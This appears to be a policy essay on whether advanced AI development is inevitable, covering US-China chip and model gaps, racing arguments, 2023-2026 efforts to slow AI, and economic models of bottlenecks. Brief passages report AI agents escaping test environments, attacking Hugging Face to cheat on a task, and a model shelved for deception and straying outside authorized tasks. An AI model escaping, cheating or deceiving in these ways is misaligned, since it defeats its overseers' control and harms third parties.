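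Once somebody has built a capable model, copies spread quickly. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the release date of each major open model with the date on which a closed model first reached the same score. The best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when it came out in November 2026 and 93 days behind by December 3. The lag is larger for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where Barry found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The true lag may be longer still, because laboratories have new models before they release them.

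### A few makers of chips

The hardware is much harder to copy. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. A few governments could therefore limit the world's supply of new AI chips even if most other countries objected.

The United States already uses this concentration against China by restricting exports of the most advanced chips and the machines needed to make them. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will stay about four years behind Nvidia until 2030, and that China probably won't make its own advanced lithography machines before then. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off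 selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home.

Satellite images support the same conclusion. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the power supply of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of China's largest AI data centers, from the cooling equipment visible on its roofs, then uses that to estimate the number of chips inside. The gap in buildings is smaller than the gap in chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts over 24 gigawatts of data centers in China, including many not built for AI. The table compares the two countries, using Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 as a unit of computing power.

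| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026 | Huawei: 1.5 million | Nvidia: about 6 million |
| Computing power of those chips | Huawei: about 1/25 of Nvidia's | Nvidia: about 25 times Huawei's |
| One very large AI data center | Horinger: about 81,000 H100s | Colossus 2: about 14 times as much |
| All data centers | Over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts |
| Best open-weight model, December 2026 | 3 months behind the closed leaders | 6 months behind |

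China is only months behind the United States despite having so few chips. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) attributes this to three American inputs: smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in data centers outside China, and the answers of American models, which Chinese companies use to train their own (distillation). *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026) cites trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips were smuggled into China through Malaysia. In November 2026 the US government and American laboratories moved to close off all three inputs, and *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag could grow to nine months.

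If this account is right, it weakens a common argument for racing, which is that China, being three months behind, would take the lead three months after the United States stopped. Chinese companies that learn partly from American models would have less to learn from if those models stopped improving. They would continue their own research, but presumably more slowly.

Export controls on China show that a few governments can deny a large country advanced chips for years. A joint limit on AI would require those governments to deny the chips to their own companies too, and the controls are not evidence that they would. The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip supply chain. If it succeeds in the 2030s, a limit on chips will need China's consent.

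### Whether the winner would dominate

People who want their country to race usually believe that AGI would bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. They argue that AGI could do most kinds of work, including research, so the country that owned it would pull ahead economically, then in technology and military power. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this argument before disputing it. The argument has had some influence in Washington, where in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program to reach AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project.

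Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead in AI would let one country dominate another. If AI improves in many small steps, a country at step 30 might dominate one at step 15 but not one at step 29. Getting fifteen steps ahead is difficult when rivals can distill the leader's models or steal them. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would keep out a determined state. A rival that saw itself losing could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centers. Armies also need weapons in large numbers, and factories take time to build them even when the design is very good.

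Supporters of racing reply that a small lead could grow very quickly. If AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A leader with many more chips could also run many more automated researchers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that people would be most likely to lose control of their AI during such a rush, and then no country would have the advantage. That is a good reason to fear the race, but a leader who kept control might still dominate.

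A larger US lead in chips makes it more plausible that the United States could gain a decisive advantage, but it also gives the country less reason to hurry. A country several years ahead in hardware could spend some of that time on safety and still be first. Supporters of racing could reply that theft or a breakthrough in training methods might erase the lead without warning. That is true, but the risk of theft is a reason to improve security before trying to move faster.

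### Whether China is racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that a country is racing to AGI if its main aim in AI policy is to get there first. By this definition, they thought in 2025 that no race was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were giving away strong models. They also cite a 2025 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher at Cambridge, who found no support in China's public statements or known investments for the idea that it was racing to AGI.

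The first of these points has lost some force, because companies now spend on a scale that only governments once could. But most of that spending is American. *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* (Hart, 2026), an article on a small trade news site, reports that China plans to invest $532 billion in computing over five years, or about $106 billion a year. The four American companies planned to spend about seven times that annual amount in 2026. China's target of 9,800 exaflops equals roughly ten million H100s, if it refers to the 16-bit arithmetic in which China normally states such figures. Nvidia's output for 2026 is probably larger.

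Chinese policy also emphasizes using AI more than building AGI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets for spreading AI through industry, public services and daily life. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of strong Chinese developers, against three American leaders. A government that expected the first AGI to decide the balance of world power would more likely gather its scarce chips into one project and keep the results secret. Chinese companies are certainly competing hard, and this evidence is indirect, but it fits a country trying to keep up and profit from AI better than one staking everything on being first.

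Supporters of racing can answer that intentions change faster than armies or industries, and that a secret project would leave no public statements. Nobody can rule out a change of policy, but a project on the necessary scale would need enormous numbers of chips, which China can't yet make, housed in data centers that outsiders can observe by satellite.

### How talk of a race can start one

In a 2018 paper, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Stephen Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. In a trust game, one government's mistaken belief that its rival is racing is enough to make both race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a country that holds back makes its rivals less likely to race, so assuming that a rival will race anyway can be self-fulfilling.

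Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles. The United States still built about a thousand, and the Soviet Union then built enough to catch up.

Talk of a race also attracts money. The AI Now Institute argues that constant talk of AGI gives the technology a "veneer of inevitability", which keeps investment flowing and gives governments an excuse not to regulate. O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, calls this process "the manufacture of inevitability". Researchers go where the money is, and other kinds of AI research lose out. AI Now and O'Sullivan also doubt that AGI is close, a view that progress in 2026 has made much harder to defend. Their argument about money does not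 depend on that doubt, since a prediction can attract funding whether or not it is true.

Talk of a race can't sustain a technology by itself. Fear of Japan led the United States to spend a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which produced little useful AI. Today's AI companies have paying customers and would compete for them even if nobody mentioned China. Talk of a race probably matters more to governments, which have to decide whether to restrain these companies and are more reluctant to do so when they believe a rival country won't restrain its own.

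## Attempts to slow AI since 2023

Since 2023, researchers, executives, employees and politicians have tried to slow AI with open letters, company policies, a White House accord, a bill and a lawsuit. If advanced AI is inevitable, all of these attempts should fail. But a failure is good evidence of inevitability only if the attempt could have worked otherwise. A letter that nobody has to obey would probably fail either way, so its failure is weak evidence. It therefore matters who had to comply with each attempt, as well as what happened afterward.

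### Three open letters

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No leading laboratory announced a pause, no government imposed one, and Musk launched an AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

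It would have been hard to tell from outside whether any laboratory had complied. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. For most of a year no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4, so someone who looked only at releases might have concluded that the laboratories had complied.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could not have studied those failures. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His argument is reasonable for research on the models themselves but less convincing for laws and inspection methods, which people could have started to develop before a dangerous model existed.

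The Future of Life Institute published a broader demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, in October 2025. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. The statement is about a sentence long and doesn't specify who should enforce the ban, and no government has adopted it.

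In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the next letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 of them had signed by September. Signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that AI companies may soon automate AI research, and that society may then need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

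This is a much smaller request than the one in 2023, since it asks for the means to slow AI development without asking anyone to slow it. It also contradicts the idea that the extra time in 2023 would have been useless, because three more years of work on these tools might have been valuable. The signatories had more power than those of the earlier letters, as their employers could hardly train a new model if they all refused to work on it, but the statement does not threaten a refusal. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", which seems true of the employees as well as the companies.

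### Amodei's proposals and Sacks's objection

Amodei published his first essay on September 12, 2026, and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was an accident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on their assigned task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

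His plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. He noted that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law discourages rivals from agreeing to produce less.

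Altman agreed within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) had described similar appeals from OpenAI three days before the essay appeared. Altman also accepted that the shift toward safety would have a downside, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Share prices of AI companies fell over the following days, so some investors apparently thought a slowdown was possible.

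This much public agreement did not end the AI race, though it might have if the race were a simple trust game. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin says that the companies see their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. He also describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if a technology is possible, somebody will eventually invent it. He thinks this is why executives talk of pacing rather than an indefinite pause. If he is right, belief in inevitability has already narrowed the policies they will consider.

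On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or independent auditors would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build the next one.
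- The government could block training or releases that were too dangerous.

The wait is the most novel part. If each generation of models let researchers build the next in half the time, and the first took six months, the second would take three months, the third six weeks, and the endless series would fit into a single year. With a 90-day wait, there could be only about four generations a year in which each model helps to build the next, and with a 60-day wait about six. The rule would mainly limit how much faster AI development can become. It would do less to slow today's development, because companies already take months over each generation and could keep using older models during the wait.

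David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb but makers of small custom models can't. This would be a strong objection to a law covering every model, but it is weaker against one that covers only frontier models. It hardly applies to the wait, which costs nothing to a company that isn't using a frontier model to build another.

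Sacks had given a different answer in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that the companies could slow down by themselves and that product liability should discipline them, without a system of government approval. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the alarm about AI "a panic". The companies are free to slow down but reluctant to do so alone. Liability works well for ordinary accidents but badly for a catastrophe so large that the company responsible could never pay for it, or that leaves nobody to sue. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

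People who want regulation also have reasons to distrust AI companies that propose it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. A limit that applied equally to everyone would tend to preserve its lead. Karpf thinks nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable. He doesn't reject slowing down, but he thinks the companies should not write the rules.

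Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and it can be built safely. These are mostly reasons why a pause would be undesirable. Only the first has much to do with feasibility, and only for a pause limited to democracies. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, so he evidently thinks one company can stop.

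OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman write that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI, but they want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Neither company proposes giving up advanced AI.

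### Promises dropped and models delayed

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others continued. Organizers of a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision as evidence, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

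This is some of the better evidence that AI development is inevitable. The company voluntarily made a specific promise, which did not hold as competition intensified. But game theory predicts that restraint by a single company will be the hardest kind to sustain.

OpenAI stopped more abruptly. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that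 the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks.

OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, about a month later than planned. It had abandoned one model but kept working on better ones, which fits Barnett and colleagues' comparison of technology to a stream that barriers delay but do not stop. The episode also shows that a company can reject a nearly finished and presumably profitable product because of its own safety tests. If those tests kept a more deceptive model from the public, the delay was worthwhile, even though it made almost no difference to when advanced AI will arrive.

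Anthropic also began to hold back again, though it had dropped its promise. In *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and moved more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

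Anthropic is also trying out its own waiting period. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that it lasts only 14 days, not the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to competition and investors. A 14-day wait would allow about 26 generations a year, so it is hardly a limit. The difference between 14 and 90 days roughly measures how much more restraint Anthropic would accept if its rivals had to accept it too.

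Some developers were not slowing down. On November 29, the day before Amodei's essay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini model's abilities. VandeHei and Allen also mention reports that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Withholding a model protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow development if the company keeps using the model to build its successor.

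### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The group would have been well placed to agree on a limit, because it included both the main supplier of AI chips, Nvidia, and its most important customers.

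The accord calls for four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord has no penalties and does not address the speed of development. It mentions that laws might eventually make sense.

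Trump described his AI "constitution" as "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks treated it as a finished solution.

In Gan's model, such a pledge does not slow the race. Audits could still reduce the danger by making companies work harder on safety. But even requiring every laboratory to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power would lower the probability of catastrophe in Gan's main scenario only from 75% to about 54%. The accord can't count as a failed attempt to limit the pace of AI, because its signatories never agreed to such a limit.

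### Congress, the courts and the United Nations

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) states the main objection in its title. The law would forbid useful existing systems if its list of precursor traits were too broad. In November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which might be easier to pass. Congress has not passed either proposal.

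Anthropic has worked on its own bill. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes a draft that would have let the government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, and in his November essay, Amodei supports letting states go further than a federal law in most areas. The draft shows that a company can support regulation in general and still prefer a weak version of it.

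A court could act sooner than Congress. On November 12, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote the companies' leaders on the danger to humanity. An injunction would bind all five companies, but it would be an extraordinary use of consumer law. The case is too new to count as a success or a failure. Executives may warn the public less often if their warnings can be used against them in court.

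In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and organizations backed a call at the United Nations for governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. That same week, the American representative told the Security Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI by international bodies. With weeks left before the deadline, governments have not agreed on any red lines. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is calling for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis has endorsed the idea.

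China has been more open to international institutions, but not to limits on the speed of AI development. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for AI cooperation. During a Chinese state visit in September 2026, the White House announced steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could build some of the trust that a later agreement would need, but it would not require either country to slow down.

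### What the public wants

In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll published in October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

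These results make it hard to argue that voter demand for AI prevents democracies from slowing it. They don't show how much voters would give up for a slower pace, or whether the issue would change their vote. They also measure what people want and fear, not whether people think AI can be stopped. Someone could easily answer "too fast" and still think nobody can control the speed. If many do, politicians will feel less pressure to act than the 64% suggests.

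### The trend so far

None of these efforts has visibly slowed AI progress, which has become faster over the same period. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 20, 2026) estimates that the length of software task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2019 was about seven months.

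However, the trend can't show what would have happened without these efforts. It is also too early to see the effects of the most recent ones, because METR's estimate describes models that companies had already trained, and Anthropic's delay affects a model it has not started training.

The faster AI improves, the more the same delay matters. The table shows how much the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown during delays of different lengths. It assumes that this length would otherwise have kept doubling every 3.6 months and that every developer in the world stopped completely.

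| Delay | Who proposed or adopted it | Growth postponed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | Anthropic, for its next model | 1.3 times |
| 6 months | Signatories of the 2023 pause letter | 3.2 times |
| 1 year | Amodei, as the lower end of what would help | 10 times |
| 2 years | Amodei, as the upper end | 100 times |

These figures are upper limits on what any realistic policy could achieve, because some developers would probably continue, and companies would accumulate chips during the delay and progress faster afterward. But the figures explain why Amodei could dismiss a pause in 2023 and believe in 2026 that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

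Defenders of inevitability can fairly point out that nearly four years of appeals, some from the heads of the leading companies, have not measurably slowed frontier AI development. Their opponents can answer that nobody has yet tried a binding limit on its speed. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to assess and disclose risks but don't limit how fast models improve. American export controls are binding, but they aim to slow China rather than frontier development as a whole.

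The lack of a binding limit is some evidence that AI development is inevitable, since a limit that governments will never adopt can't stop it. That evidence is fairly weak, because the leading companies have been asking for a common limit only since September 2026, and three months is a short time to pass a law. The case for inevitability would be much stronger if Congress required a 90-day wait and companies found ways around it, or if the United States complied and Chinese companies took the lead. If the wait held, it would be much harder to argue that no coalition can slow AI.

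## How far more intelligence speeds up problem-solving

The claim that humanity needs advanced AI for energy, climate and space depends on how much faster people would solve these problems with far more intelligence. Almost everyone agrees that it would help, but some serious people expect projects to be finished twice as fast and others a hundred times as fast.

### The compressed century

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. It would have no body, but it could order materials and direct laboratory equipment. Amodei called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and tried to predict what it would do in its first five to ten years. He used the same definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026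 essay on AI's risks.

He borrowed his main question from economics. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots, and a project that is short of something else may gain little from more intelligence. The *returns to intelligence* are how much faster or better people solve a problem when they apply more or better thinking to it. Amodei listed five things that limit these returns:

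- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells divide at their own pace, and experiments often have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments are slow to change.
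- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light.

Most of these limits loosen with time. Physicists can't get missing data by reasoning alone, but a clever enough AI might help them build a bigger accelerator sooner.

Amodei's main forecast was that such an AI would make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He estimated that about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as gene editing, drives more than half of progress in biology, and he thought more talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for instance, but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. The discoveries often came from small projects, so money was probably not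 the main limit.

The late discoveries are his best evidence. If inventions always followed soon after their prerequisites, as Barnett and colleagues believe, there would be few overdue ones for an AI to make. The repeated success of a few people is weaker evidence, because a scientist who makes one great discovery then gets better laboratories and students for the next.

Amodei was open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very skeptical of 100 years in one, even though the average speed would be at least as high in the first case. The longer period leaves time for work that more intelligence can't speed up. A chain of experiments that takes three years however clever the experimenters are will fit into a decade but not into a year.

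He called his forecast the "compressed 21st century" because he expected AI to do in a few years what human biologists would otherwise do by about 2100. By that account AI is helpful rather than necessary, since people would make the same progress without it, decades later. That delay would be too long for a patient with cancer but probably acceptable for settling Mars.

### The part of a project that isn't thinking

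Simple arithmetic shows how much the waiting matters. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that people spend thinking, and suppose AI does that thinking *k* times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. A project that used to take one unit of time now takes (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*, so it is faster by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors. If thinking takes up 40% of a project's time and AI makes the thinking 100 times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 0.004 = 0.604 of its former time, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast. If thinking takes up 95% of the time, the project is about 17 times as fast.

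| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

In the top row, a superintelligence that thought infinitely fast would finish only slightly sooner than an AI that thought ten times as fast as people. The other steps are the bottleneck, meaning they limit the speed of the whole process however fast the thinking becomes.

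With *k* = 100, a tenfold speed-up like the one Amodei forecast would require thinking to take up about 91% of a project's time. The share is far lower in biology, where animal experiments take months and human trials take years. He could still be right, because the formula ignores that many teams can work in parallel, which doesn't shorten any one project but produces more discoveries a year. It also ignores that better thinking can make some experiments unnecessary. If better planning cut the physical work in the 40% example by two-thirds, the project would be 4.9 times as fast instead of 1.7.

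An AI that chooses better experiments may be far more useful than one that only thinks faster. The number of experiments that can run in parallel depends on their cost, and a thousand cell cultures cost far less than a thousand prototype reactors.

Sometimes AI can replace an experiment. AlphaFold, a narrow system from Google DeepMind, predicts protein shapes, which can take laboratories months or years to measure. Amodei cites it as a proof of principle. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and where no such data exist, somebody has to make the measurements first.

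### Why ideas get harder to find

Economists describe research with an *idea production function*, a formula for how many new ideas a given effort yields. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use

New ideas per year = *q* × *R*^λ × *Q*^φ

where *R* is the effort spent on research, *Q* is the stock of existing ideas and *q* is a constant. They set λ at 1, so twice the effort yields twice the ideas, and φ at −2, so each new idea is harder to find than the last. To keep the stock growing at the same percentage rate after it has doubled, society then needs eight times the research effort.

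The value of φ comes from work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research productivity falls as fields mature. In their best-known example, keeping up Moore's law now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

Suppose the stock of ideas is growing by 1% a year when research effort rises a hundredfold overnight and stays there. With Jones and Tonetti's values, the stock would grow by 59% in the first year. After ten years it would be about three times its original size, which would have taken about 115 years at the old rate. The second decade would add only about 23 years' worth of growth at the old rate, because the easier ideas would already have been found.

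The first decade looks rather like Amodei's forecast. However, *R* covers everything research needs, including laboratories and equipment, so an AI that multiplies only the thinking doesn't multiply *R* a hundredfold.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, suggests that the falling productivity of research may be only a minor obstacle. Increasing the number of trained human researchers 18-fold takes years, but doing the same with artificial researchers would take hours if a company diverted computers from other work, or weeks if it had to install new ones. The report limits this claim to the cognitive part of research, because artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and collect data.

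### Weak links

In 1986, the failure of a rubber seal called an O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, one of the most advanced machines of its time. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the O-ring, in which one bad part can ruin the value of all the others. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2019 paper. According to a summary by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, bottlenecks may hold back growth even when machines do most of the work, but growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

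Jones and Tonetti estimate how large this effect could be. Suppose AI performs some tasks infinitely well, and those tasks make up a share *s* of the economy's costs. If nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Cognitive work might be a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, doing all of it infinitely well would raise output by about 19%. With a σ of 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and with 0.75 output would more than triple. The size of the gain therefore depends heavily on σ, which is hard to measure.

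The 19% also looks low because the calculation keeps the output of every other task fixed, so displaced office workers add nothing by moving to other work. If the freed resources could do the remaining work equally well, the gain would be nearly 80%, which is still modest for infinite intelligence.

The history of computing gives the weak-link view some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this is because computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. An AI that also made that decision would remove the weak link in his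 example, so the history of computers is an imperfect guide to AGI.

Jones and Tonetti find that progress has come mostly from giving machines new tasks. If machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no further tasks, American businesses would have lost at least 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. This estimate relies on ChatGPT's judgment of when machines took over each task, a measurement that Jones and Tonetti call "heroic".

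In the paper's simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If machines in every industry improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer applies once income is infinite, but growth would be extraordinary well before then.

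### If machines did the physical work too

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) make the opposing case in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They argue that AI capable of broadly replacing human labor could plausibly make the economy grow about ten times as fast, an acceleration like that of the Industrial Revolution. Companies could manufacture AI workers, which they can't do with people. More output would pay for more of these workers, who would produce still more output and find more new ideas.

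They considered nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and found none decisive. They also thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because land, energy and capital are hard to accumulate quickly. This matters for the claim that AI is necessary for energy, because it implies that abundant energy is partly a condition of explosive growth and not only a benefit of it.

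The two sides agree on more of the mathematics than their forecasts suggest, since growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do everything. They disagree about when, if ever, machines will take over the last human tasks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap largely to how seriously economists take weak links. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), an optimistic reply written after a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen sooner and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Past data can't settle the disagreement, because no economy has automated nearly all of its work.

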